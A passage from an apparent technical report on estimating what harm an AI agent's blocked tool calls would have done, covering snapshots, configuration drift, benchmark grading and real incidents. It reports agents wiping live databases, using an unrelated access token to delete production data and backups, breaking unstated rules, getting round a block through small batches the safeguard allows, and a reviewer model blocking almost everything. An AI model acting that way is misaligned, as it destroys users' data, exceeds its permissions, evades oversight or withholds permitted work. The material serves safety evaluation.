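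The records take little storage. On SABER, the median effects report was 0.9 KB and the median raw trace was 62.5 KB, so 1,000 blocked calls would need roughly 1 MB for the reports or 60 MB for the traces. The snapshots contained a median of 407 bytes of new data.

Snapshots of larger systems can need much more space. An ordinary overlay copies a whole file the first time a program changes any part of it, so one small edit to a 100 GB database file could take up another 100 GB. DeltaBox avoids this by using storage that copies only the changed 4 KB blocks. A snapshot also grows as the live system changes, because it keeps the old version of everything the live system overwrites. An engineer who runs the blocked call soon after it was blocked can then delete the snapshot and keep only the diff and the trace.

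## When the preview or copy differs from the live system

Running a blocked call in a copy shows exactly what the call does to the copy. The live system might have changed differently, for any of five reasons:

- The state changed between the block and the calculation. For example, someone may have emptied the folder that the blocked command would have deleted.
- The copy is smaller than the live system or has no traffic. A command that locks a test table for a moment can lock the real one for an hour.
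- Other machines depend on the one the engineer copied. A second database server may need an index that the first never uses.
- The preview ran against the wrong target, such as a test account with the same folder names as the real one.
- The code behaves differently when it runs again or in isolation, as when an installer finds files from an earlier run and skips most of its work.

### Changes between the block and the calculation

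Suppose the shop's blocked DELETE targeted customers who hadn't logged in for a year, and the engineer counts them three days later. By then, 600 of the original 41,200 have logged in, and another 450 accounts have passed the one-year mark. The new count is 41,050, only 150 below the original, but the list is wrong about 1,050 customers. The engineer can remove the extra 450 by replacing the current time in the query with the time of the block. To recover the missing 600, the engineer needs a snapshot or a log, because each login has overwritten the previous date.

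The agent can cause a bigger error by continuing to act after the block. If it deletes the same customers in small batches that the safeguard allows, an engineer who later tests the original command will find nothing left to delete and label the command "no effect". The snapshot therefore has to be taken before the agent's next step.

In cloud systems, the live state often differs from the files that are supposed to describe it, which engineers call configuration drift. Yang and colleagues found in interviews that engineers changed live systems directly during outages. Engineers also did this while tuning performance or debugging, because clicking a button is quicker than editing and deploying a file.

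Drift can make a late preview badly misleading. Suppose a safeguard blocks a `terraform apply` on Monday, and that night an engineer moves an overloaded database to a larger server through the cloud provider's website. Terraform plans changes that would make the live system match its files, so Tuesday's plan includes moving the database back to the smaller server. A label based on that plan would include damage that Monday's run could not have done.

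Some drift is accidental. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) mentions automatic software updates, and bugs that create a virtual machine without its security settings or apply permissions to only some of the intended services. An engineer who tries to copy the live system by deploying its configuration files to an empty account would miss all of these differences.

It isn't clear how common drift is. Yang and colleagues created 372 cases of it in five Terraform projects to test a repair tool, so the number doesn't measure how often drift occurs in practice. They also point out that cloud providers' audit logs record changes regardless of which tool made them. An engineer without a snapshot can use these logs to work backward to the state at the time of the block, although the logs can list events out of order and include resources that existed only briefly.

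Readings of the live state can also be wrong. Abuzakuk and colleagues tested an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud systems, and made one of its monitoring tools return empty text without an error. The agent's success rate fell from 50% to 40% at detecting faults and from 22.2% to 11.1% at locating them. A stronger model might notice the problem more often, but a simple labeling script could not tell an empty folder from a failed reading, because both would give it an empty reply. The researchers' remedy is to check each fact with two different tools.

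### How often previews match on Ethereum

Blockchains let researchers isolate the effect of a changing state on a preview's accuracy. Ethereum is a shared ledger on which people can run programs called smart contracts. Many computers execute every transaction and must all reach the same result, so the rules are public and repeatable. A transaction usually waits between a few seconds and a few minutes before it runs, and other transactions can change the ledger in the meantime. Researchers can preview a transaction during the wait and then compare the preview with what happened.

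To speed up processing, the system in *Forerunner* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) predicted which other transactions would run before each transaction, then tried that transaction in the resulting state. It handled 13 million live transactions over ten days in March 2021 and received about 93% of them before it had to execute them.

| Test | Share of transactions received in advance | Share weighted by running time |
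|---|---|---|
| Real state exactly matched a single prediction | 68.81% | 51.40% |
| Real state exactly matched one of several predictions | 87.59% | 84.64% |
| Transaction took the same steps as in a preview | 99.16% | 98.41% |

The last row is much higher because it allows the values to differ. For example, a purchase on an exchange may go through the same steps as in the preview but buy fewer coins because the price has risen. The preview then gets the type of effect right but the amount wrong. The first row probably understates how often a single preview gives the right result, since some differences in state don't affect the outcome.

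When the system knew the real state, the ledger it computed matched the rest of the network's in all 121,210 blocks (batches of transactions) that the researchers checked, as the formula for D implies.

*Seer* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why small changes in state can matter so much. In Ethereum data from 2022, the average smart-contract transaction had about four points where its next step depended on the ledger's current contents. For instance, an auction contract might close the sale if the highest bid exceeds the reserve price and extend the bidding otherwise, so one more bid can change what the same transaction does. Seer simulates the expected order of transactions and learns from past behavior, and it predicted every such step correctly for about 80% of complex transactions.

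Zhang and colleagues also found that the more transactions they previewed from the same starting state, the more of them took a different path in the real run. *FAFO* (2025) describes a very fast blockchain system that gives up some accuracy in these previews for speed. An operator who tests a whole day's blocked calls against one nightly snapshot makes a similar tradeoff, and can expect worse labels than from a separate snapshot for each call.

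Even on a blockchain, a mismatch can come from errors in the preview's own rules as well as from a changed state. *Dissecting the EIP-2930 Optional Access Lists* (Heimbach, Kniep and colleagues, 2023) studied lists that users can attach to a transaction to declare which parts of the ledger it will use. A good list lowers the fee. For about 71% of the transactions that could have benefited, the ideal list could not be worked out from the ledger as it stood after the previous block. But many of the lists users submitted had a simpler fault. Of 91,255 flawed lists, 38,942 included the transaction's recipient, which Ethereum already covers automatically. The researchers traced many such mistakes to the software that generates the lists. An engineer who finds a mismatch should therefore check the preview's rules as well as the state.

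Previews for ordinary users have the same weakness. *WalletProbe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) tested ten browser extensions that show users what a transaction will do before they approve it. In all ten, the preview could differ from the final result if an earlier transaction in the same block changed the state. *WalletProbe* calls this an inherent limitation. As a partial remedy, *OMNIINTENT* (2026) describes simulating the transaction in several plausible versions of the next block and warning the user unless it succeeds in most of them.

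These previews all predict a future state, while an engineer labeling a blocked call looks back at a past one. The engineer should do considerably better than 69% with a snapshot from the moment of the block. An engineer who computes the label a week later without a snapshot could do much worse, because the state has had days to change instead of seconds.

### PGAIBench: missing size, traffic and machines

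Ethereum's computers all hold the same ledger and apply its transactions in an agreed order. In a company's system, many users compete for the same database tables at once and servers with different jobs depend on one another, and even a perfect copy of the data can leave out both.

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of what such copies miss. PostgresAI sells database clones, and PGAIBench is its benchmark for changes that AI models make to PostgreSQL databases. Each test executes the changes on a running cluster under concurrent load, so the benchmark records Y(1) instead of predicting it. The cluster has a primary server, which accepts changes, and a standby, which replays the primary's log to keep its own copy up to date.

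Frontier models acting alone caused 13 measured harms. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but on one task it broke an unstated rule against restarting the database in all five attempts. Three of those attempts broke the live primary, and the other two stopped at a rehearsal only because a check on the results failed.

PostgresAI proposes dividing the work among three components. One model, the Analyst, drafts a change but can't write to the live database. A conventional program, the Actor, first runs each step on a two-server clone. A separate model, the Auditor, reviews the evidence from the clone and approves or rejects the change. The Actor then applies only the approved steps.

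Rehearsal on the clone stopped broken queries, lock stalls and replication hangs automatically, without using a language model. The article's general examples show how the last two can happen:

- **Lock stall.** Adding a rule such as "order totals can't be negative" in the ordinary way locks the whole table while PostgreSQL checks every row. If a slow report is already reading the table, the command has to wait, and new queries on the table wait behind it.
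- **Replication hang.** Raising a certain limit on locks on the primary before raising it on the standby makes the standby stop replaying changes, until someone restarts it with a limit at least as high.

If the slow report has ten minutes left and the table normally receives 50 queries a second, up to 30,000 queries could arrive while the table is blocked. A diff of the data would still show only one new rule, as it would in a copy with no other users. A computed label for a schema change should therefore include how long the command held its locks and what else was using the table.

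The clone rehearsal also missed some harms. In one case, xAI's Grok 4.7 dropped indexes, structures that speed up searches, because they looked unused on the primary server. A replica, a second server that answered read-only queries, relied on them and became badly impaired. PostgreSQL counts index use separately on each server, so a count of zero on the primary doesn't show whether a replica uses the index. The documentation for pgbot, another developer's inspection tool, gives the same warning. To catch the problem, the engineer would have needed to add a replica to the clone, run the replica's usual queries and measure their speed.

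A fast test on a small table misled one of the AI reviewers, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, into approving a command that makes a column mandatory. The command normally has to check every row while it holds a lock, so a larger table stays locked for longer. An engineer can partly correct for size by scaling up the test time. If the check takes 0.2 seconds on 100 MB, it should take about 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, on 500 GB. It could take even longer if the small table fits in memory and the large one doesn't.

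Other effects can't be predicted by multiplying the result of a small test. PostgresAI found that a function creating temporary tables passed testing with no idle connections but caused contention with thousands of them. Dropping a table takes milliseconds on a 128-row copy, but dropping the 5.1 TiB table in one of the benchmark's scenarios can stall the standby.

PostgresAI then replayed the models' changes through its proposed system, which blocked 12 of the 13 harms and approved 377 of the 378 other changes. These figures reflect the clone and the Auditor together, so neither measures the clone's fidelity. The company describes the replay as "retrospective and in-sample", meaning that it reused changes from its own earlier tests. Some of the 378 other changes had never been classified as safe, so approving one wasn't necessarily correct. The sample of 13 harms is also small, and three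 of them probably came from one model's attempts at one task. The figures suggest that rehearsal and review are useful together, but they are a poor estimate of how well the system would work at another company.

A copy that is smaller than the live system, or lacks its traffic or some of its machines, usually makes a call look less harmful than it would have been. If the copy loses 12 tables, the live system would very probably have lost them too, but a "no effect" label from a small, quiet copy is much weaker evidence, at least for commands that lock tables or change settings. Copies can also make calls look more harmful than they would have been. Claude Haiku 5.5, another of the reviewers, overreacted to noisy measurements from the clone and blocked almost everything.

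### Previews that reach the wrong database

A preview aimed at the wrong system can do the damage it was meant to predict. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a July 2026 case that a developer described on Reddit. The developer had given Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 direct access to a website's live database and permission to run commands and fix problems.

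The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. The command can use a "shadow" database, a disposable one that the Prisma toolkit empties and rebuilds for the comparison. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow, so Prisma reset all 22 tables, including those for users and reviews. Prisma did not recreate two of them because the files it used for the rebuild were out of date. The site was a personal project, and most of its data was recovered from backups and other sources.

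If a safeguard had blocked this command, the command's name would have suggested a harmless comparison. That would have been correct if the address had belonged to a disposable database, but it belonged to the live one, so D was the loss of the site's data. The engineer therefore has to find out which system an address belongs to before labeling the call.

An engineer's own test on a copy of the server can also reach the live database, because the copy's settings files often contain the live system's addresses and passwords. The engineer can prevent this by cutting off the copy's network access or replacing the passwords.

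A preview of the wrong system can also produce a false "no effect". Suppose an engineer previews a blocked deletion while their command-line tool is set to a test cluster. The test cluster returns a "not found" error for the object, and a labeling script records that the blocked call would have failed. To prevent this, the script should first check that the previewed system's account number or server ID matches the one in the record of the blocked call.

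### What to record at the moment of blocking

Chen and colleagues showed with Ethereum that a detailed record can stand in for a live system. Their recorder saved incoming transactions and blocks with their exact timing. They then restored a copy of the ledger to its earlier state and replayed the traffic with the same gaps between messages. The replay's results were close to those of the live run over the same ten days.

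An operator can test whether a record is good enough by taking calls that the safeguard allowed, computing each call's effect from the record alone, and comparing the result with what happened on the live system. If the computed diff matches the actual one for 196 of 200 allowed deletions, fidelity for deletions is 98%, and the other four may show what the record lacks. That figure doesn't apply to schema changes, whose effects depend far more on traffic. If the safeguard blocks nearly all schema changes, few are left to check, so the selective labels problem returns on a smaller scale.

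Some of the necessary information lasts for months, such as old versions of scripts in git. Other details, such as which queries were waiting for a lock, can disappear within seconds. A safeguard that blocks a call should save the short-lived details immediately and make sure that the operator keeps the rest:

- the full call, including the values of its variables, the current folder, and the agent's account and permissions;
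- the exact target, as an account number, server ID or database address, not a nickname such as "prod";
- the queries that were running or waiting, the age of the oldest open transaction, and the number of connections;
- a snapshot of the files the call could affect, and of running processes if it could affect those, from before the agent's next step;
- the time of the block and the database's position in its own log, which, with a suitable backup and the archived log, lets an engineer rebuild a PostgreSQL database as it was at that point;
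- the size of each table or folder involved, and index-use counts from every server;
- the standbys, replicas and outside services that depend on the target, with their settings;
- the version of each tool, and the contents of any script the call would have started;
- other users' changes from the block until the call would have finished, with their timing;
- the agent's own later actions, so that an engineer can separate their effects from those of the blocked call.

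## Judging whether the computed change would have been harm

An engineer may know exactly which rows a blocked call would have deleted but not whether deleting them would have done harm. Wu and colleagues point out that a user can ask for a deletion in one task that would be harmful in another. Hu and colleagues, who built the SABER benchmark, give the example of resetting a database, which can be routine during development and catastrophic in production. The diff can be identical in both cases, so labeling the outcome requires judging whether the change would have been harmful, as well as computing it.

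### From a diff to a grade

A grader can work through four steps:

1. Compare the change with what the user authorized.
2. Find out whether anyone could rebuild or restore what the call would have destroyed.
3. Estimate the cost of the loss.
4. Assign a grade.

A diff often makes it easy to compare what an action would have done with what the user asked for. One SABER task asks the agent to deal with old files from a project called web-preview. One tool moves only that project's files, while a quicker one empties a cache that several projects share. The quicker tool's diff lists files from two projects that the user never mentioned.

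Other cases are less clear. When Wu and colleagues built their benchmark of harmful tools and safe counterparts, they dropped 39 candidate tasks in which the tool copied files and then deleted the originals. The user had asked to move those files, so the deletion affected files the request covered, and a copy survived.

The grader should record whether an action exceeded the request separately from whether it would have caused harm. An agent can exceed the request without causing harm, for example by leaving behind an unwanted temporary file. A user can also authorize a loss by mistake, for example by asking the agent to reset what they wrongly believe is a test database. Permission makes a loss harmless only if the person who gave it had the right to do so and knew what they would lose.

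The second step can often be done with a test. If a fresh build in a copy recreates a folder, the folder is replaceable. If an engineer can restore the backup that existed at the time of the block, and the blocked call wouldn't have deleted that backup too, the data was recoverable.

The cost is then that of the cheapest remedy:

cost = min(cost to restore, cost to rebuild, cost of doing without)

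This assumes that somebody would have noticed the loss and chosen that remedy, which depends on r, the response of people and connected systems.

To grade the harm, an operator could adapt the scale from ToolEmu, an agent test that uses a language model to simulate tools. The scale is reprinted in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026). Mild outcomes are small and often reversible, such as deleting a non-critical file that the user could usually recover from the trash or a backup. Severe outcomes are often irreversible and include losses above $1,000 and leaks of confidential information. The scale also includes the likelihood of the outcome, but a computed diff already removes much of that uncertainty.

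### Four deletions

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space on a shop's server, and a safeguard blocks four deletions. Staff time costs $80 an hour.

| Item | Authorized? | Cheapest remedy | Cost | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `build` folder | Yes | Run the build again, which takes 6 minutes | $8 | None |
| `src` folder, the only copy of the source code | No | Rewrite six weeks of work | $19,200 | Severe |
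| Table of 4,000 warranty registrations, with a tested backup | No | Restore last night's backup and re-enter 12 registrations, which takes 3 hours | $240 | Mild |
| The same table, without a backup | No | Ask 4,000 customers to register again, at $5 each | $20,000 | Severe |

The last two deletions have the same diff, 4,000 missing rows. The $19,760 difference depends entirely on whether a usable backup exists elsewhere. If a backup exists but nobody has tested it, the grade should be "mild or severe" until an engineer tries to restore it.

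The grade for the build folder also depends on a test, because someone may have put a hand-edited file in it. A fresh build would not recreate that file, so comparing the new folder with the old one would show the loss.

The $1,000 threshold is arbitrary. A large company would barely notice that loss, while a student might struggle to cover it. An operator should record the estimated cost with the grade so that others can apply a different threshold.

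### The direct effect as a surrogate

Medical researchers often use a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about because it is quicker or easier to obtain. An operator who measures harm by the number of deleted rows is using D, the direct effect, as a surrogate for H.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can replace the real outcome in a trial. With the agent's call a in place of the medical treatment, its central condition is

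P(H | D, a) = P(H | D)

Once we know the change, knowing which call made it should not improve our prediction of the harm. This condition fails if two calls delete the same rows but one of them first prints the rows to a public log. It also fails if one kind of call usually runs on test systems and another on production systems, because the kind of call then helps predict harm even when the diffs are the same. A grader can reduce both problems by checking a trace of what the call read and sent, and by recording the backups and the type of system.

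A surrogate can even improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors expected drugs that suppress them to save lives. In a trial whose results appeared in 1991, 63 of 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. Something similar could happen with a safeguard that blocks the deletion of a million old log files. The block would look like a great success if judged by the number of files saved, but if the disk then filled up and the shop's database stopped, the block would have caused harm.

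Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin raised a deeper objection to Prentice's criterion in 2002. The criterion compares patients who have the same surrogate value after treatment, but who may not have been alike before treatment. Someone whose heartbeat is regular on a placebo may be healthier than someone whose heartbeat is regular only because of a drug. Selective labels cause the same problem when judging blocked actions. If most of the large deletions that a safeguard allows are cleanup jobs staff have already checked, its log will make large deletions look harmless.

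### Agreement in agent-safety benchmarks

If judging harm is partly a matter of opinion, we need to know how often graders agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when most cases are harmless. Two graders who each label 90% of cases harmless at random will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

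Hu and colleagues had three people independently sort 100 SABER runs into six categories based on whether the agent did harm and how the task ended. The graders' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.698. On the simpler question of whether a run was harmful, kappa ranged from 0.783 to 0.959 across pairs of graders.

Human auditors also checked 360 decisions that involved SABER's model judge, and agreed with 350 of them. In one disputed run, the agent had printed part of an access token. In another, it had removed the password from a database in what looked like a production system, though only programs on the same machine could connect. The auditors considered both runs harmful, but the model judge did not. The dispute was over how much exposure counts as harm, so a more exact diff would not have settled either case.

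The audit covered only decisions that involved the model judge, so it left out the runs that fixed rules had caught. Those made up 4,198 of the 6,015 runs that SABER labeled harmful, or about 70%. Hu and colleagues estimate 99.45% agreement across all 9,308 runs, but they count every rule-based decision as correct.

Wu and colleagues later found many mistakes in those rules. These are some of the actions that the rules could count as harmful:

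- changing a database setting to `journal_mode=DELETE`, because it contains the word "DELETE";
- running `crontab -l`, which only lists scheduled jobs;
- running `bash -n`, which checks a script's syntax without executing it;
- removing expired rows from a database;
- resetting a local database when the user had asked for exactly that.

A diff would have prevented the first three mistakes, since none of those commands removes data or installs anything, but not the last two, which really would have deleted rows. Deciding whether those deletions would have been harmful requires a judgment about scope and value.

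Correcting the rules lowered the harm rate of all nine setups that Wu and colleagues rescored, by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points. For the agent without any approval, the rate fell from 22.9% to 19.7%, which removed about one in seven recorded harms. For Caper, the correction removed about one in four. False alarms make up a larger share of recorded harms when real harm is rarer.

Model judges can also differ in strictness on the same scale. Plaut had two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, score the same runs for safety from 0 (worst) to 3 (best). Qwen gave runs by Llama 3.1 8B an average of 1.39, while GPT-5 mini gave them 0.90. Qwen's average was higher for 27 of the 28 agent setups, but both judges ranked GPT-5 as the safest. The choice of judge therefore probably matters less for comparing two approvers than for estimating how much harm either one prevented.

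### Intercepted medication errors

Hospitals have faced a very similar problem for decades. When a pharmacist catches a tenfold overdose before a nurse gives it, nobody sees what the dose would have done to the patient.

Ranchon, Salles and colleagues (*Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, 2011) studied a French teaching hospital where staff intercepted 329 faulty chemotherapy prescriptions in a year. Pharmacists judged that 191 would have had no impact on the patient. For each of the other 138, two physicians independently estimated the harm on a scale from none to death, taking the patient's history into account. The physicians' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75 in hematology, 0.51 in oncology and 0.42 in lung medicine.

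The paper reports that the interceptions avoided "four to eight deaths". The two numbers are the graders' separate totals, not a statistical margin of error. Both hematologists counted three deaths. In oncology, one grader counted one and the other three, and in lung medicine the counts were zero and two. Some cases were hardly debatable, such as a prescription for 592.5 mg of vinblastine instead of 9.48 mg.

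The physicians' estimates also left out what staff would have done if they had discovered the error immediately. A grader who makes the same simplification by assuming that nobody would have restored a deleted table will tend to exaggerate the harm.

Members of one panel can agree with each other and still disagree with another panel. In *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*, seven experts reached near-consensus on 42 of 47 errors, but their grades matched those of the original classifiers for only 25 and were usually higher where the two differed. Graders can disagree even when the patient did receive the drug. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a team that reviewed the same records twice, a year apart, agreed fairly well with its own earlier decisions about whether a drug had done harm (kappa 0.74), but agreement between different reviewers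 was much lower (kappa 0.24).

One remedy is to average several judges' scores. In *A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors*, Dean and Barber (1999) asked 30 health professionals to score 50 errors from 0 to 10 by their potential outcomes. *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, which adopted their method, reports that they recommended at least four judges. But for blocked calls, averaging can hide a disagreement about a fact that someone could check. If two graders give a deletion 0 because they trust the backup and two give it 10 because they don't, the average of 5 describes an outcome that none of them expects. Testing the backup would be more useful than adding a fifth grader.

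### Fixed rules and model judges

Grading by fixed rules is the easiest kind to check. An auditor can read a rule such as "deleting files that a fresh build recreates is harmless", and it gives the same result every time. An operator can also write the rules before anyone knows which calls the safeguard will block, so it's harder to choose rules that make the safeguard look good. Written rules help human graders too. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists applied detailed guidelines to the same patient records and discussed their differences before the study began. Their agreement on severity, measured by kappa, was at least 0.76 at the start and 1.0 a year later.

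SABER's rules make mistakes in cases their writers didn't anticipate. Applying rules to diffs instead of command text would avoid many of these mistakes, but a rule that treats every deletion from a production table as severe would still wrongly flag the deletion of expired rows. SABER also doesn't let its model judge overrule a rule, so a false alarm stands even if the judge could have recognized it.

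The main argument for model judges is that they can consider the request, the project's notes and the diff together. In SABER, the model judge identified 1,817 harmful runs that the rules had missed, including some in which steps that each looked reasonable added up to harm. Model judges can also grade thousands of cases that people don't have time to read.

The operator's choice of model partly determines whether the change is judged harmful, as Plaut's scores show. Wu and colleagues caution that the same model's judgment can also vary from one run to the next.

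It makes sense to use rules for questions that a test can answer, such as whether a backup restores, and to have a model or a person judge whether a vague request covered the change. The model or person should be able to override a rule if they record the reason. People should then regrade a random sample of all the decisions, including the rule-based ones.

Grouping similar cases can reduce the number that people have to grade. *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study* reduced 203 errors to 67 distinct ones, had judges score those, and copied the scores to the rest. An operator could do this for blocked calls, but the calls in each group must share the facts that determine the grade. For example, deletions of backed-up tables would need a separate group from deletions of tables without backups.

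### Hindsight and blinding

A grader who knows that an approver blocked a call may treat the block as evidence that the call was dangerous. The grade then partly repeats the approver's verdict, and an approver that blocks too much gets credit for blocking harmless calls.

Knowing how badly an action would have ended can also distort judgments of whether it was reasonable. In a 1991 experiment, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge descriptions of medical care that were identical except for the outcome. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

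For blocked calls, this bias is most likely to affect judgments of scope. A grader who knows that `src` was the only copy may conclude that "free up disk space" obviously didn't cover deleting it, but might have been less sure if another copy existed. One way to avoid this is to have someone judge scope from the request and the list of changes before anyone looks up backups or costs.

Information found after the block is still valid evidence of harm. If an engineer discovers a week later that the backup was already corrupt, the harm should be graded as severe, because the deletion would have been permanent. The discovery shouldn't affect whether the approver's decision is judged reasonable, because the approver had no way of knowing about the corruption.

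An operator can hide which calls the safeguard blocked by mixing diffs from blocked and allowed calls, all in the same format, and asking graders to assume that every call ran. The judges in the study of newborns were similarly told to assume that each medication error reached the patient. The material given to graders should leave out the approver's reasons and end at the call itself, because the agent's next message often reveals the block.

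Allowed calls with known outcomes can also show whether the graders are accurate. In *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, a panel of seven clinicians scored errors with unknown outcomes and 15 errors from the literature with known minor, moderate or severe outcomes. If graders of blocked calls give a low severity score to an allowed deletion that cost $50,000, their other grades are less trustworthy.

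Medical researchers often skip these precautions. The systematic review *What is the evidence that a pharmacy team working in an acute or emergency department improves outcomes* found only two studies in which an independent group graded severity, and three that blinded the graders.

Blinding will rarely be perfect, because blocked calls tend to look more dangerous than allowed ones and graders may guess which were blocked. An operator can measure how much this knowledge affects scores by telling a randomly chosen half of the graders which calls the safeguard blocked. If those graders give the blocked calls an average of 6 out of 10 and the other graders give them 5, knowing about the block added about one point.

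## What people and connected systems would have done next

The harm from losing a table depends partly on how people and connected systems respond, r. People may notice the loss late or find a copy of the table that nobody knew about, and other programs may react within seconds. An engineer can compute some of these responses by replicating more of the connected systems, but no replica includes the people who would have responded.

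### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The fullest accounts come from the two companies involved. Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* a day after the deletion. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, which hosted the database.

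The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when a login credential didn't match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single delete request. The volume held the live database, and within nine seconds the database and the backups stored with it were gone.

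If a safeguard had blocked that request, an engineer could easily have computed D. The request named the volume, and Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS's newest other backup was three months old. The engineer would naturally have concluded that the call would have permanently destroyed three months of records.

On Saturday, people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

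It had done so by April 27, according to a post by Crane quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. An engineer who checked the dashboard for backups would therefore have overestimated the harm the blocked call would have done.

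D stayed the same from Friday to Monday, while the apparent loss shrank from three months of data to a few days of disruption. Some of the disruption came from Stripe, a connected payment service that kept billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks, though the later recovery probably shortened it. Stripe's records also reduced the loss by helping PocketOS rebuild the bookings.

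The harm also depended on how the deletion was requested. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to requests from programs, so an identical request a week later would probably have done PocketOS much less harm.

In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer described losing a business's bookings, customer details and financial records to a database command, and asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. According to the reply marked as the solution, Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume, but not a command that emptied a database on an intact volume. The customer had no backups of their own and was trying to rebuild the data from the database's log.

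The PocketOS data was easier to recover than the data in the other case, even though the PocketOS call also deleted backups. Counting missing rows would make the two cases look alike. To judge a blocked deletion, an engineer has to ask the hosting provider what it can restore after that kind of deletion. The provider may not know at first, as Crane found. Crane had also publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which may have made the recovery more urgent.

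### Payments and messages

The ledger shows exactly how much a payment would have taken out of the account, but the payer's final loss would have depended on how soon someone reported the mistake and whether the recipient had already moved the money.

An FBI team asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers. In 2023, it took on 3,008 cases involving $758 million and got $538 million (71%) frozen, according to the bureau's internet crime report. That rate is probably too high for fraudulent payments in general, because the team only takes on cases where a freeze still seems possible. Freezing the money also doesn't guarantee that the victim gets it back. The frozen money was about 4% of the $12.5 billion that people reported losing to internet crime that year, but that share is probably too low for bank transfers, because the total includes cryptocurrency and other payments that a bank can't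 call back.

If people typically recovered 71% of the money they sent to fraudsters, the expected loss from a blocked $50,000 transfer to a fraudster would have been $14,500. If they recovered 4%, it would have been about $48,000. Neither rate applies to a payment sent twice to an honest supplier, who would usually return the money or deduct it from the next bill.

Refunds can also come from someone other than the recipient. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, reported that customers lost £460 million in 2023 to scams in which they made the payment themselves. Victims got back £287 million, or 62%, but some of this came from the banks' own funds. That money reduced the customers' loss but not the total loss, because the fraudsters kept what they had taken.

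Responses to messages are harder to estimate. Suppose a safeguard blocks an email that would have wrongly told a supplier to cancel an order. The supplier might have canceled the order at once, called to check, or not opened the email until after a correction arrived.

An operator can use earlier mistakes to estimate how people would have responded to a blocked action. If recipients acted on 6 of the last 40 wrong messages before a correction reached them, 15% is a reasonable first guess at the chance that they would have acted on a similar message. For deletions, the operator can run a drill by removing a disposable table and timing how long staff take to notice and restore it. Records of real deletions tend to make staff look quicker than they are, because the records omit losses that nobody has noticed.

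### Cascades through connected systems

Programs are usually easier to predict than people because an engineer can read their rules or run a copy. But one change can trigger a chain of many programs, and the later effects may be much larger than the first.

On February 28, 2017, an engineer working on S3, Amazon's file storage service, ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem used for billing. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes what followed:

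1. One input was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended.
2. The extra servers supported two other subsystems. One keeps track of every file's location, and the other assigns space to new files. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart.
3. S3 couldn't serve requests in that region during the restarts. It was fully back to normal 4 hours and 17 minutes after the command.
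4. Other Amazon services that stored data in S3 also failed, including some that start new virtual machines and run customers' code.

If a safeguard had blocked the command, an engineer could have computed step 1 from the command and a list of servers. The engineer could also have predicted much of step 2 by checking each subsystem's minimum capacity, and AWS has since added such a check to the tool. A list of the services that depend on S3 would have been enough to predict much of step 4.

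The length of the outage was much harder to predict, even for Amazon's own engineers. They hadn't fully restarted either subsystem in the larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since. The restart and its safety checks took longer than they expected. A test on a small copy would probably also have led them to underestimate the time.

According to Meta's engineering report, the outage of Facebook and its sister services on October 4, 2021, began when a command meant to measure the capacity of the network between Meta's data centers disconnected all of them. Meta had a tool to check such commands, but a bug let this one through. The outage is therefore an observed Y(1) for an action that a safeguard should have blocked.

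Meta's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, then lost contact with the data centers. Communications of the ACM recounts that the servers responded by withdrawing the routes that other networks used to reach them. The servers were still running, but nobody outside could find them. An engineer could have predicted this step by including the DNS servers and their rules in the copy.

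Effects outside Meta would have been harder to predict. Billions of devices kept looking up the missing addresses, and Packet Clearing House, an organization that supports internet infrastructure, saw a 40% worldwide increase in stray DNS traffic, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The operators of those devices and networks control how they behave, and Meta can't replicate all of those systems.

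Repair can also depend on the system that has failed. Amazon couldn't update the entries for individual services on its public status page for the first two hours of the S3 outage because the page's control panel relied on S3. During Meta's own outage, its engineers lost many of the internal tools they normally used to investigate problems. Someone estimating how long a blocked action's damage would have lasted should therefore check whether the repair tools would still have worked.

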